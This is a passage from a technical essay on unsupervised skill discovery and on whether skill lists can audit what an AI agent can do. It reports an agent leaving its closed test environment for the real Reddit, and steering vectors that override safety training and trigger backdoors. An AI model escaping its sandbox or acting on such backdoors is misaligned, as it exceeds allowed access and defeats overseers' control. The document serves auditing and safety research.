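The proof applies to rewards that depend on the state alone. It also covers rewards for actions if the state includes the previous action, which multiplies the number of states. It covers rewards for doing things in a certain order only if the state also records what happened earlier. For example, a robot that starts at a random point on a circular track and observes only its position has the same occupancy whether it runs clockwise or anticlockwise. The two behaviours are therefore the same point in the polytope,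 and a list that includes every corner could still leave one of them out.

The proof also assumes exact optimisation, with no errors from exploration or the discriminator, and lets each skill be any policy. In practice, one network has to produce all the skills. A limited network may be unable to produce some occupancies, which could leave holes in the polytope or split it into separate pieces. Eysenbach and colleagues leave open whether this reduces the number of distinct skills. Their objective uses individual states, as DIAYN's does, so the limit doesn't necessarily hold for methods that use final states or whole trajectories.

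Two simple changes don't solve the problem. Including actions as well as states in the objective raises the limit from S skills to S × A, but in a three-state example this version still found only three of the six corners, no more than the original. The other change trains a separate policy for each state-action pair and rewards it for producing that pair as often as possible. Eysenbach and colleagues construct a world with three states and two actions, and a reward for which none of these policies is optimal.

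### Making skills separable

Yang and colleagues reply that people who reuse skills rarely start from the average of all of them. They pick one skill and train it further, so a list should be judged by how far each corner is from the nearest skill on it. Mutual information doesn't measure this, because a set of skills that is spread out can score the same as a set with two skills close together.

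They therefore propose a second measure called LSEPIN, for "least separability and informativeness":

LSEPIN = min over z of I(S; 1_z)

Here 1_z is 1 when skill z is running and 0 when any other skill is. The measure is how much the state reveals about whether a skill is running, for the skill that is hardest to identify.

"Variational Intrinsic Control" gives an example in which two of three options lead to the same state. If the program draws each of those two a quarter of the time, the set has the same mutual information as a set of two distinct options. But its LSEPIN is only 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit for the set of two, because an observer can't tell the duplicates apart. An inventory could use LSEPIN to find duplicates.

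*Unsupervised Skill Discovery with Bottleneck Option Learning* (2021) had already used similar measures for the separate dimensions of a skill code. Yang and colleagues object that a program can improve those scores by rearranging the codes without changing the agent's behaviour.

Among sets with the same maximal mutual information, a higher LSEPIN provably lowers an upper limit on the distance from the worst-placed corner to its nearest skill, under further assumptions that include a large number of states. Because the sets must still maximise mutual information, their skills all come from the same circle, so the third action in the three-action world is still missing from the list.

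### A method that should reach every corner

So that skills are not confined to the circle, Yang and colleagues replace the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and is also METRA's starting point. Their objective, WSEP, adds up the distances between all pairs of skills, counting each pair in both directions. Suppose any two states are a distance of 1 apart. In the world with three actions, the first two corners are then 0.6 apart and the third is 0.4 from each of them. Three skills at the three corners score 2 × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 2.8. If the third skill repeated one of the first two, the score would be only 2.4, so the complete list scores higher.

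WSEP can still miss a corner that is very close to another, because a further skill near some remote corner may add more to the total. Large distances can also be unhelpful. On an endless line of positions, two skills would score highest by moving ever farther apart, which would leave them far from everything in between. *Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control*, an earlier method from 2021, sends each skill as far as possible from where it started and penalises it for going the same way as another. Yang and colleagues class this as maximising a lower bound on WSEP, so it offers no stronger guarantee.

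Their last method, projected WSEP, comes with a proof that it reaches every corner. It learns one skill at a time and maximises

min over λ of W(ρ(s|z_new), Σ λⱼ ρ(s|zⱼ))

where W is the Wasserstein distance and the weights λⱼ, which are never negative and add up to 1, define a mixture of the earlier skills. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes this as novelty against mixtures. A new skill has to differ from every combination of the old skills as well as from each one separately.

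In the world with three actions, suppose the first skill always takes action 1. The policy furthest from it, at a distance of 0.6, always takes action 2, so that becomes the second skill. Always taking action 3 is 0.2 from the nearest mixture of these two, so it becomes the third. Every achievable occupancy is now a mixture of the three skills, so the largest possible distance is zero and the search ends with a complete list.

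The general argument is similar. A corner can't be a mixture of other points, so while any corner is missing, some policy lies at a distance greater than zero. If there are V corners, V rounds are enough. Yang and colleagues credit an earlier method, SFOLS, as the first to find every corner with a finite number of policies, but SFOLS may also learn many policies along the edges and faces between corners.

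The proof assumes that the distance is strictly convex, which rules out ties between a corner and a point partway along an edge. With a finite number of states, the ordinary Wasserstein distance is piecewise linear, so these ties can occur. Yang and colleagues treat them as extreme cases and suggest temporarily adding the tied point to the list, then continuing to train until the skill reaches a corner. This will probably work, since the greatest distance always occurs at some corner, even if other points tie with it.

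Three practical conditions are harder to meet.

1. Someone has to choose the cost of moving from one state to another. Yang and colleagues say this may take strong prior knowledge, so the question of which differences matter comes back.
2. Each round has to find the true maximum. In a test on a branching maze, the last skill moved away from the others but did not enter a branch that no skill had explored. Of the five agents compared, this one had the highest WSEP score, 31.6, against 15.3 for a mutual-information method with an exploration bonus, and its list still lacked part of the maze.
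3. Every corner needs its own round of training. With 10 states and 4 actions there may be 1,048,576 corners, and at one minute per round the list would take two years to finish. Each update also involves calculating the Wasserstein distance many times to find the nearest mixture.

The guarantee doesn't extend to METRA. The proof about corners concerns the whole occupancy, but to make training practical, Park and colleagues use a version of the objective that depends only on the last state of an episode.

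Yang and colleagues also report correlations between 0.92 and 0.99 between their separability measures and the simulated ant's performance on later tasks, but they calculated these from only three agents, one of them untrained. The main support for the method remains the theorem, which shows that a complete list exists and that an ideal program could find it, though the list would often be too long for anyone to read.

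### Building behaviour from a short list

A different reply is that a list doesn't need to contain every behaviour if people can build the missing ones from its entries. Such a list would be a basis for behaviours, as the letters of the alphabet are for words.

The simplest way to combine skills is to mix them by drawing one at random for each episode. Mixing can't produce a missing corner, because no corner is a mixture of other points. In the world with three actions, for example, every mixture of the first two skills spends exactly a fifth of its time in state 1.

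Chaining is more powerful. A second policy, the controller, observes the state and switches codes during the episode while the skills stay frozen. The agent can then take any action that at least one skill would take in the current state. If the controller may switch at every step, and the skills together cover all 4 actions in each of the 10 states, chaining can produce all 1,048,576 deterministic policies. A reviewer could verify that coverage with 40 checks, one for each state-action pair. In the world with three actions, the check would fail because neither listed skill ever takes the third action.

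A set of skills can be complete without being a useful list of what an agent can do. If an agent has four actions, four skills that each repeat a single action in every state form a complete basis, but "always action 1" only names an action. A list of every command that a robot's motors accept is complete in the same sense, but no one would have learned about box riding from it. Longer skills are more informative, but they restrict what chaining can produce because the controller can't switch partway through one.

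The number of possible chains also quickly exceeds the length of any finite list as the chains get longer. With k skills and n steps, where a step means running one skill for a fixed time, there are kⁿ possible chains. For example, a robot on an open floor with four skills, which move it one square north, south, east or west, has 4ⁿ possible chains of n steps.

| Steps | Chains of four skills | Squares where the robot can finish |
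|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 9 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 121 |

A reviewer who cares only about where the robot finishes could read the whole list for ten steps, but one who cares about the route, perhaps because a staircase is in the way, would face over a million chains. The table assumes that each skill changes only the robot's position. If the robot can also pick things up, the order of the steps affects the result as well as the route, so many more chains have different outcomes.

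The number of possible combinations grows even faster when skills can run at the same time. In DUSDi, a method by Hu and colleagues, a controller can also chain the combined skills. If a list of 15 entries allows 125 combinations at each step, it allows 1,953,125 chains over three steps.

A safety reviewer would also have to look for dangers that appear only when skills are chained together. "Picks up an object", "goes to the window" and "opens the gripper" are each harmless, but an agent that does them in sequence could drop a flowerpot into the street. The reviewer can use a planner like the one in DADS to search for a chain that leads to a particular bad outcome, but has to think of the outcome first.

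A description of a chain is also less reliable than the descriptions of its parts. If each skill behaves as described nine times in ten, and the failures are independent, a chain of ten goes entirely as described only 35 per cent of the time. The true figure may be lower, because each skill after the first starts wherever the previous one stopped, so the failures may not be independent. This matters for METRA because *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* reports that the path each code produces depends on the starting point. Each description would have to hold from every state in which any skill can leave the agent, and ten skills already make a hundred ordered pairs to test.

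## Whether the list describes the agent one already has

Even a complete list of skills could describe the wrong agent. VIC, DIAYN and METRA each train a new policy from random weights, but a reviewer usually wants to know about an existing agent trained for another purpose. How much one can learn about that agent from the new policy's skills depends on what "can do" means.

### Three meanings of "can do"

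In the broadest sense, an agent can do whatever its body and environment permit. A behaviour counts if any policy would produce it, even if nobody knows how to train that policy. Empowerment measures this, because its calculation leaves out the agent's controller.

"Can do" may also mean what an agent could learn with a given training budget. What it can do then depends on its starting weights, learning algorithm, reward and amount of training data, as well as on its body.

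In the strictest sense, what an agent can do is what it will do on some input with its weights fixed. Only the input can change, such as the agent's starting position, the objects around it or its instructions.

The table applies these meanings to the hide-and-seek agents after 100 million episodes, when the seekers had learned to use ramps but nobody had yet seen them ride boxes.

| Meaning | What can vary | Could the seekers ride boxes? |
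|---|---|---|
| Permitted by the body and environment | The whole policy | Yes, because the simulator let agents move along with a box they were holding |
| Learnable | Anything that training can change within the budget | Yes, if the budget covered a few hundred million more episodes |
| In the frozen agent's repertoire | Only the inputs | Probably not, though an unusual starting position might have triggered it |

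Which meaning matters depends on the decision. A company that plans to publish a model's weights should care about what other people could train the model to do. Someone about to switch on a robot with fixed weights needs to know what the robot can already do.

Standard skill discovery samples the behaviours an agent could learn. If a cheetah trained with DIAYN does a backflip when given skill code 17, its body allows backflips and DIAYN can learn them. A different cheetah trained to run forwards may never do one. The list can also leave out something the existing agent does all the time, as DIAYN's list for the ant left out walking in a straight line.

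A frozen agent that takes no instructions and always acts the same way in the same state follows one deterministic policy. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 1,048,576 such policies. A perfect list of what the agent's body permits would include the policy it follows but would not identify which one that is, so better exploration would not solve this problem.

### Keeping the agent and varying its inputs

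To list the repertoire of a frozen agent, a reviewer could leave the policy alone and vary only what it receives. Suppose the agent is a household robot that takes spoken commands. Write u for the command, s₀ for the state in which the robot hears it and s_f for the state in which it stops. Each command then plays the part of a skill code, although nobody trained the robot to make its responses easy to tell apart. The VIC objective becomes

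C = max over p(u) of I(u; s_f | s₀)

In VIC, training can raise the mutual information by changing the policy, but here it can change only how often each command is drawn. The robot and its surroundings fix the probability of each outcome under each command. C is therefore a channel capacity, like empowerment, but its channel also includes the robot's controller.

When there are only a few commands and outcomes, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can find the capacity as follows.

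1. Run the robot many times under each command and record how often each outcome occurs.
2. Start by giving every command the same probability.
3. For each command, calculate D(u) = Σ p(s_f|u) log₂ [p(s_f|u) / p(s_f)], which measures how far its outcomes differ from the average over all commands.
4. Multiply each command's probability by 2^D(u), then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
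5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until D(u) is the same for every command still in use. That value is the capacity.

Here is an invented example with four commands and three outcomes.

| Command | Outcome | Starting probability | D(u) in bits | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the cup" | Cup on the table | ¼ | 1 | ⅙ |
| "Bring me the cup" | Cup on the table | ¼ | 1 | ⅙ |
| "Open the door" | Door open | ¼ | 2 | ⅓ |
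| "Wait" | No change | ¼ | 2 | ⅓ |

The mutual information starts at 1.5 bits. After one round, all three outcomes are equally likely and it reaches its maximum of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which corresponds to three behaviours. Three is the right count for these four commands, and it describes the robot itself rather than a newly trained policy.

The algorithm only adjusts the probabilities of commands already in the table. If "Clean the window" made the robot throw the cup through the glass, the capacity with that command included would be 2 bits, or four behaviours, but the algorithm would not add it. Adding commands can never lower the capacity, so the figure for a short list is a lower limit on the figure for all possible commands. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a robot could receive 10³⁰ different ten-word strings.

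Rare accidents also barely change the count. Suppose a fifth command, "Hurry up with the cup", has a 99 per cent chance of putting the cup on the table and a 1 per cent chance of breaking it. Adding this command raises the effective number of behaviours only from 3 to 3.004. A reviewer who tried the command 100 times would have a 37 per cent chance of never seeing a broken cup.

To go beyond a short list, the reviewer would need a program that proposes new inputs. The reviewer could keep the robot's weights fixed and reward the program when a discriminator recognises the input from the outcome, as DIAYN rewards a policy. The exploration problem would then return, because unfamiliar commands would tend to get low rewards. Lu and colleagues' task generator for GPT-4o also searched a fixed model's inputs, but it kept tasks because they were new, not because they led to distinguishable behaviour.

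The reviewer would also have to separate the robot's influence from that of its surroundings. If the inputs included the cup's starting position, the reviewer could infer the input from the cup's final position even if the robot never moved. The objective therefore holds s₀ fixed. To study different starting positions, the reviewer could repeat the calculation for each one.

### Sorting recordings of the agent

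Another method that leaves the agent unchanged is to record it and sort the recordings into skills. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 episodes of Minecraft played by VPT, an agent that OpenAI had already trained. VPT plays from screen images using a keyboard and mouse.

The method turns each frame into a list of numbers and assigns it to one of K skills, each with a typical frame. It searches for the assignment with the lowest total penalty. The penalty rises when a frame differs from its skill's typical frame, when frames close together in time get different labels, or when the overall use of the skills departs from a target, usually equal use. A second stage looks for repeated sequences of skills. If "gather wood" is often followed by "build a table", the pair becomes a higher-level skill.

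To check the results, the researchers used game logs to label what the agent was doing, with either 44 detailed skills or 14 broader ones. They measured the overlap between discovered and logged segments as a share of the time covered by either. When each discovered skill had to mean the same thing in every episode, the overlap was 33 per cent for the broader labels and 12 per cent for the detailed ones. Two earlier methods scored between 2 and 8 per cent, even though they were given the agent's actions and the correct order of the subtasks. The new method is clearly better on Minecraft, but its list of skills would still often misdescribe what the agent was doing. The earlier methods did better on the simplest task in Craftax, a two-dimensional game.

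The second stage produced a different hierarchy for every one of the 500 Minecraft episodes. When Harvey and colleagues applied it to the logged labels instead, it produced 151 hierarchies for the broader labels and 293 for the detailed ones. They explain that it treats nearly identical sequences as entirely different, so small errors in the labels increase the number of entries.

VPT's weights did not change, and the sorting method needed neither the weights nor the actions. The list therefore describes the agent that made the recordings. But it shows only what the agent did in those episodes, not what it could do in others. The researchers kept only successful episodes and stopped each one when the agent had collected two blocks of stone. This is sensible for learning how to collect stone, but it leaves out everything VPT does when it fails. They also set the maximum number of skills in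 advance, so a behaviour that appeared in a single episode would probably share a label with a more common one.

A reviewer cannot run the entries in this list on the original agent either, because VPT has no input that selects "gather wood" as the sorting method defined it. To use the skills, the researchers trained separate policies to imitate the segments, so a reviewer who ran an entry would be watching an imitation of VPT. This training did require the recorded actions. In Minecraft, an agent that combined these policies through the discovered hierarchy collected a log half the time.

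### Recordings of hide-and-seek

In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) sorted recordings of several agents acting together. Their method also leaves the agents' weights unchanged and doesn't need access to them. It gives each recorded episode one code for the team's behaviour and another for each agent's part in it. Training adjusts the codes so that an agent's code and the current state together predict that agent's actions. A penalty reduces unneeded detail in the codes. Episodes with similar codes form clusters, and a person can look at examples from each cluster.

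In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and they earned a reward unless both chose B. Each agent had learned both behaviours. The method found three clusters for the team, which matched the three combinations the agents had learned, whereas combining their separate lists would give four. Clustering the team's behaviour is therefore useful for an inventory, because it shows which combinations occur.

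The codes lost some information. In a game where three agents climb hills, the researchers divided the episodes into five equal groups according to how far apart the agents ended up. A small network given only the team's code identified the right group 54 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

They also applied the method to OpenAI's published hide-and-seek agents. They took four saved versions from different stages of training, which people had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes of each, mixed them and removed the labels. The resulting clusters matched the four labels well, both for the whole group and for individual agents.

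This is the most direct evidence that an unsupervised method can recover meaningful behaviour from agents somebody else has trained. However, each label belonged to a whole saved version, so the clusters could match the labels if the versions differed in any consistent way, even one unrelated to forts or ramps. None of the four versions had reached the box-riding stage, either. Omidshafiei and colleagues therefore tested whether the method could separate stages that people had already described, not whether it would have drawn attention to the strategy that had surprised the original researchers. A few episodes of box riding mixed in with hundreds of episodes of ramp use might have formed their own cluster or disappeared into a larger one.

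### Strategies for a language model

Language models can take a skill code as a few words in the prompt. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) put labels from "Strategy 1" to "Strategy 5" in front of mathematics questions and trained models to respond differently to each label. They wanted a model's five attempts at a question to differ more, so that at least one would more often be right.

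A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Write x for the question, z for the strategy number and y_t for the token at position t. The intrinsic reward for a whole response is

r = Σ log { p(y_t | x, z, y_<t) / [(1/N) Σ p(y_t | x, z′, y_<t)] }

where y_<t stands for the tokens already written and the inner sum covers all N strategies. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 under the current strategy and 0.1 under each of the other four. Its average probability is 0.18, so it earns log₂(0.5/0.18) = 1.47 bits. In the main experiments, the model also earned a reward for a correct answer. At each step, the program drew a strategy at random, generated several responses and made the better-scoring ones more likely.

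The researchers trained on 2,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested on 500 others. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts was correct for the best run of each kind.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
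| R1-Distilled-Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% |

The intrinsic reward improved the two larger models and made the smallest much worse. For Qwen, the intrinsic reward alone raised the score from 86.0 to 91.2 per cent, without any information about which answers were right. Training often collapsed, and the researchers did not evaluate runs that showed clear signs of collapse.

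The strategies are less impressive as a list of what the model can do. In one Llama model, strategy 2 gave clean step-by-step solutions, strategy 3 began by repeating the problem and strategy 4 was long-winded. Strategy 1 was often chaotic, and strategy 5 resembled strategy 2. In a Qwen model, different strategies produced answers in Spanish, Chinese or programming syntax. Shah and colleagues observe that differences between tokens tend to reflect formatting or paraphrasing, not different ways of solving a problem. Such strategies are much like a robot's static skills. In some collapsed runs, the model produced a different kind of gibberish for each strategy. Training with 10 or 20 strategies did not increase the share of questions with at least one correct attempt.

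The reward is also a poor basis for counting skills. With five strategies, the mutual information cannot exceed log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, or 1.61 nats, yet the average reward near the end of one Qwen run was 8.05. If that figure is in nats, it would mean about 3,100 effective skills from only five strategies. The formula gives all five strategies equal weight at every token, even when earlier tokens already show which one is running, so the model can be rewarded repeatedly for the same difference.

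UpSkill keeps the model's original weights fixed but trains about 80 million added parameters that change its responses. The five strategies therefore show what the model could learn, and they may not describe the model as it was before training.

An assumption in the paper's theory suggests how to get closer to the original model. Suppose the average of the k strategies has to match the original model's responses exactly. Then for any response τ,

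p(τ | x, z) ≤ k · p_original(τ | x)

If the average of five strategies has to match the original model, a response with a probability of 50 per cent under one of them must have had a probability of at least 10 per cent before training. The strategies could then only divide up what the model already did. Shah and colleagues use this assumption to prove a link between mutual information and accuracy, and they acknowledge that it is hard to enforce strictly. Their main runs on GSM8K had no penalty for moving away from the original model. In a separate test, they trained Qwen with the intrinsic reward and such a penalty. Its accuracy on single attempts was 55.0 per cent, close to the original 53.4, compared with 61.6 per cent without the penalty. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the responses were similar, but strictly enforcing this constraint would make the list much more relevant to the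 model a reviewer started with.

### Changing the activations instead of the weights

*Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) looks for hidden behaviour without changing any weights. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes on lists of numbers called activations. The method adds the same list of numbers, a steering vector, to the output of an early layer. Training adjusts the vector to change the activations in later layers as much as possible, without anyone specifying which behaviour to look for.

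This method used a single prompt to produce vectors that overrode a model's safety training, triggered backdoors (behaviour deliberately hidden in the model) and brought out abilities the model did not normally show. Its purpose is closer to an audit than UpSkill's is, because it searches an existing model for behaviour that a reviewer may not know about.

The list may still include behaviour that no input would produce in the frozen model, because the vector can put the model into an internal state that no prompt would. If a steered model explains how to pick a lock, its weights contain enough for that explanation, but a user who can only type might have no way to get it. To find out, the reviewer would have to look for a prompt with the same effect. Someone who can download the weights and add a vector can get the behaviour whether or not such a prompt exists.

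There can be many more vectors than distinct behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, a follow-up post from 2024, starts from one vector and finds others that have very similar effects, although each is at right angles to all the rest. To avoid duplicates, one could require vectors to be at right angles, so that none can be made by combining the others, but this would still have allowed more than 800 entries here for roughly one behaviour.

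### Measuring what an agent's actions change

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, leave both weights and activations alone. They record agents that browse websites or use software tools, then train a separate network to estimate how much each action reveals about what happens later. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the average of

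I(a; s* | s)

over the states s that the agent visits. Here a is the agent's action and s* is the state a random number of steps later. Classical empowerment uses the best possible choice of actions, while this version uses the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state therefore scores zero, however much it could do. In these experiments, the actions varied partly because the agents received many different goals.

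In two small games, the researchers also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the highest value each game allowed. As they added boxes to a grid or disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the agents fell further below that maximum. This gap directly measures the difference between what an environment permits and what a particular agent does in it.

On websites, agents with higher effective empowerment generally did better at their tasks. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites, though each figure comes from only four models. It was 0.39 across all four sites combined.

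None of these studies used skill codes to audit a trained agent for unplanned behaviour, but Song and colleagues came across such behaviour while comparing empowerment with task scores. On a copy of Reddit inside a closed test environment, a Qwen model did badly at its tasks but had fairly high empowerment. The recordings showed that it had left the environment in 43 of 106 episodes, mostly to visit the real Reddit. The mismatch between its empowerment and task scores was noticeable without a test written to detect leaving the environment.

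Errors can also produce a high score. In a simulated customer-service job for a shop, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because they made many invalid requests and received a different error message each time. Effective empowerment is a single number for each agent, state or action, so a reviewer still has to read the recordings to find out whether an unusual score comes from an escape or from error messages.

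## How one could tell whether a skill list is complete

A reviewer who has a list of skills for the right agent still needs to know the list's recall, which is the share of the agent's real behaviours that it contains. If the agent can do 200 things, at some agreed level of detail, and 50 of them are on the list, the recall is 25 per cent. The reviewer can count the skills on the list but usually doesn't know how many things the agent can do, and no commonly used measure estimates that total.

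### What the common measures count

| Measure | What a high score shows | How an incomplete list could earn one |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator accuracy | An observer can tell the listed skills apart | Two skills that go to opposite corners of a room score 100% |
| Effective number of skills | The list has many distinct entries | Fifty poses count as 50, whatever else the agent can do |
| State coverage | The skills together reach many places | A single gait, used in every direction, covers the whole floor |
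| Reward on later tasks | Some skill is a good starting point for the chosen tasks | The list has to help only with those tasks |

Discriminator accuracy can rise as recall falls. If the discriminator confuses two skills that a person would consider different, deleting one of them makes the discriminator more accurate, even though the list is now less complete.

The effective number of skills doesn't show what share of an agent's behaviours a skill list covers. The version that Eysenbach and colleagues report for DIAYN counts only the codes in use, so with 50 equally likely codes it stays at 50 throughout training. A count based on mutual information is more useful, but the reviewer still has to divide it by the number of behaviours the agent has. Researchers knew that number in two small worlds, where Gregor and colleagues' agent reached about 99.5 of 100 outcomes and Strouse and colleagues'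 best agents reached about 90 of 103. These figures are close to recall, but they cover only end states, and a walking robot has no obvious total to divide by.

State coverage can be compared with a total if someone knows how much of the world the agent can reach, but that total counts places rather than skills. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, the GenDa paper, counts the one-unit-wide floor squares that an agent visits in 48 episodes with randomly drawn skill codes. For a robot in a kitchen, it counts completed tasks instead. The number of episodes also matters, because 48 random draws from a list of 100 separate skills would run only about 38 of them.

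The same paper shows that a skill list with high coverage can still contain unreliable entries. A version of GenDa without the component that withholds information about overall position from the policy covered a lot of ground in training but did poorly at reaching goals from random starting points.

Coverage and distinguishability can also conflict. In *AMPED*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained agents with one reward for exploring and another for making skills distinguishable, then compared how each reward would change the network's weights. The two changes conflicted in more than 99.9 per cent of the samples for a simulated walker and a four-legged robot, and in about 78 per cent for a robot arm. A better score on one measure is therefore poor evidence of a better score on the other.

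### The benchmark for later tasks

Reward on later tasks is the most widely used of these measures. Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021), in *URLB*, turned it into a standard test, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. It has three simulated bodies with four tasks each:

- a two-legged walker that has to stand, walk, run and flip
- a four-legged robot that has to stand, walk, run and jump
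- a robot arm that has to reach four different positions

An agent first trains for up to 2 million steps without a task reward, then gets 100,000 steps to learn each task with the reward. The score compares its performance with that of an agent trained on the task reward for 2 million steps, so 100 per cent means that the unsupervised stage made later learning about 20 times faster. Laskin and colleagues chose this kind of score partly because they thought it was hard to find a general measure of how diverse an agent's experience is.

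One study tested eight methods with ten random seeds per task. The best scored 40 to 70 per cent, and the three skill-based methods, including DIAYN, did worse as a group than methods that only explore. In nine of 18 comparisons, a longer unsupervised stage brought no improvement or made the results worse. If the score measured how complete a list is, this would mean many lists stopped growing or shrank as training went on.

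CIC changed the ranking in 2022, scoring 79 per cent higher than APS, the next best skill-based method, and 18 per cent higher than ProtoRL, the best method without skills. Laskin and colleagues compared the methods by interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest.

In 2025 Xiao and colleagues compared 13 methods on the same 12 tasks, again with ten seeds. The table gives their reported interquartile means for seven of the methods.

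| Method | Learns skills? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SD3 | Yes | 77.4% |
| BeCL | Yes | 75.4% |
| CIC | Yes | 75.2% |
| APT | No | 67.7% |
| METRA | Yes | 61.0% |
| CSD | Yes | 54.9% |
| APS | Yes | 43.6% |

METRA covered more ground than competing methods in its own paper's experiments, but here it ranks below a method that learns no skills. Several of these tasks don't involve travelling far. On the four-legged robot's jumping task, for example, METRA scored 300 points and BeCL scored 727.

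The order at the top is less certain, since SD3 is Xiao and colleagues' own method and leads by only two points. Cho and colleagues report that their own method, AMPED, does significantly better than BeCL, CIC and five others, but they don't name SD3 among them. Scores from *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can't simply be added to the 2025 table, because the benchmark has changed. The 2026 paper uses 16 tasks, adds a simulated cheetah and gives the agent only camera images. The agent trains on data that four exploration methods had already collected, and is then tested on how well it generalises to tasks without training on them first.

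### Why fast learning doesn't require a full list

An agent can do well on this benchmark without a skill list. Xiao and colleagues include an agent that starts each task from random weights, and it beat DIAYN on all four walker tasks and all four arm tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. On one arm task, it scored 116 points and DIAYN scored 12.

Agents that have a skill list use very little of it. To choose a CIC code for a task, Laskin and colleagues set all 64 of its numbers to the same value and try different values, for instance 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. These eleven codes all lie on one diagonal of a 64-dimensional cube. The search takes 4,000 steps, and the remaining 96,000 are used to train the chosen skill further. In their main results, Xiao and colleagues start from a skill picked at random. The final score then depends on how well an average skill adapts, and the behaviour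 that earns it may never have been on the list.

In their experiments on later learning, Eysenbach and colleagues took the best skill from several unsupervised runs and trained it further, so the result depends on the single best entry across several lists.

A theorem in *AMPED* shows why a varied list can speed up learning without being complete. Suppose an agent has a few recordings of a target behaviour and has to pick the most similar skill. The distance between two behaviours is half the sum of the differences between their state occupancies, which is 0 if they spend their time identically and 1 if they share no states. Write δ for the smallest distance between any two skills on the list, and ε for the distance from the target to its nearest skill. The agent picks the right skill with a probability of at least 1 − η if the number of recordings n satisfies

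n ≥ (2/Δ²)(S log 2 + log H − log η), where Δ = δ − 2ε

Here S is the number of states and H the number of steps in an episode. The theorem applies only if Δ is positive, so the distance from the target to some skill must be less than half the smallest distance between skills. The theorem therefore assumes that the list already contains a skill close to the target.

Adding a missing behaviour can even weaken this guarantee. In the world with three states and three actions, the two skills that maximise mutual information are 0.6 apart, and the missing third policy is 0.4 from each of them. Suppose the target is the first skill, so ε is 0. Δ falls from 0.6 with two skills on the list to 0.4 with the complete list of three, and the number of recordings in the guarantee rises by a factor of (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25.

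### DIAYN's imitation test

Eysenbach and colleagues came closer to measuring recall in a different experiment, in which they checked a list against behaviour from outside it. They took a recording of states, without the actions, and used DIAYN's discriminator to find the skill most likely to have produced it:

ẑ = the code z with the largest product of q(z|s) over all states s in the recording

Because the program multiplies the probabilities, one bad mismatch can rule a skill out. Suppose a recording has three states, and the discriminator gives skill A probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 in those states and skill B 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Skill B is more likely in two of the three states, but the products are 0.144 for A and 0.036 for B, so the program chooses A. It then runs that skill and measures how far the new trajectory is from the recording.

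In the main test, the recordings came from running DIAYN again with a different random seed, so no skill on the list had produced them. The results combined 600 such tasks on the inverted pendulum and mountain car. DIAYN imitated the recordings more closely with 50 skills than with five. It also did better than a version that learned how often to draw each code, and slightly better than one with less random skills.

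A reviewer could turn this into a recall test by setting a maximum distance and reporting the share of the 600 recordings that have a match within it. Eysenbach and colleagues instead report the distances, which can shrink without the agent learning any new kind of behaviour. For example, every skill might balance the pole at a different point on a one-metre track. With five evenly spaced skills, the average distance from a random target to the nearest skill would be 5 centimetres. With 50, it would be half a centimetre, but the list would still contain only pole balancing.

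The discriminator's score was a good predictor of how close the imitation would be. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that in safety-critical settings, a user could avoid tasks where this score is low. A reviewer could also take a low score as a sign that the list lacks the recorded behaviour. But a high score doesn't prove a match, since the discriminator that Campos and colleagues plotted assigned skills to parts of a maze the agent had never entered.

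The test has a more basic limit because the same algorithm produced both the list and the recordings. If DIAYN never learns a behaviour, that behaviour will be missing from both, and the omission won't lower the score.

A separate test with the half cheetah had four target skills: standing upright, flipping onto its back, rolling onto its nose and doing a handstand. The program found good matches for all but the handstand. Four targets are too few to estimate recall. Even if they had been a random sample of everything the cheetah can do, true recall could be anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent.

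### A proposal: plant behaviours and count how many turn up

A reviewer could create a known total by planting behaviours in the agent. The test would go as follows.

1. One team trains a copy of the agent to perform 20 additional behaviours, each in response to a particular input, and then freezes its weights.
2. Another team, which knows neither the behaviours nor the inputs, uses a discovery method to list what the copy can do.
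3. The first team counts how many of the 20 are on the list.

If the list contains 14 of the 20 skills, the estimated recall is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 88 per cent. Finding all 20 would support a claim that recall is above 86 per cent. To support a claim that it is above 99 per cent, the second team would have to find 299 out of 299.

These figures assume that planted behaviours are as hard to find as unplanned ones, which is doubtful. People can only plant what they think of, and a behaviour trained deliberately may be more consistent than one that arose by accident. The first team could make the test harder by planting actions that can't be undone, behaviours with very rare triggers, and small movements such as a hand gesture.

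Researchers could also test a method on a behaviour that has already surprised people, such as box riding. If the method sorts recordings, as Omidshafiei and colleagues' does, they could mix box riding into ordinary ramp use at rates of one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand, and find the rate at which the method stops separating the two.

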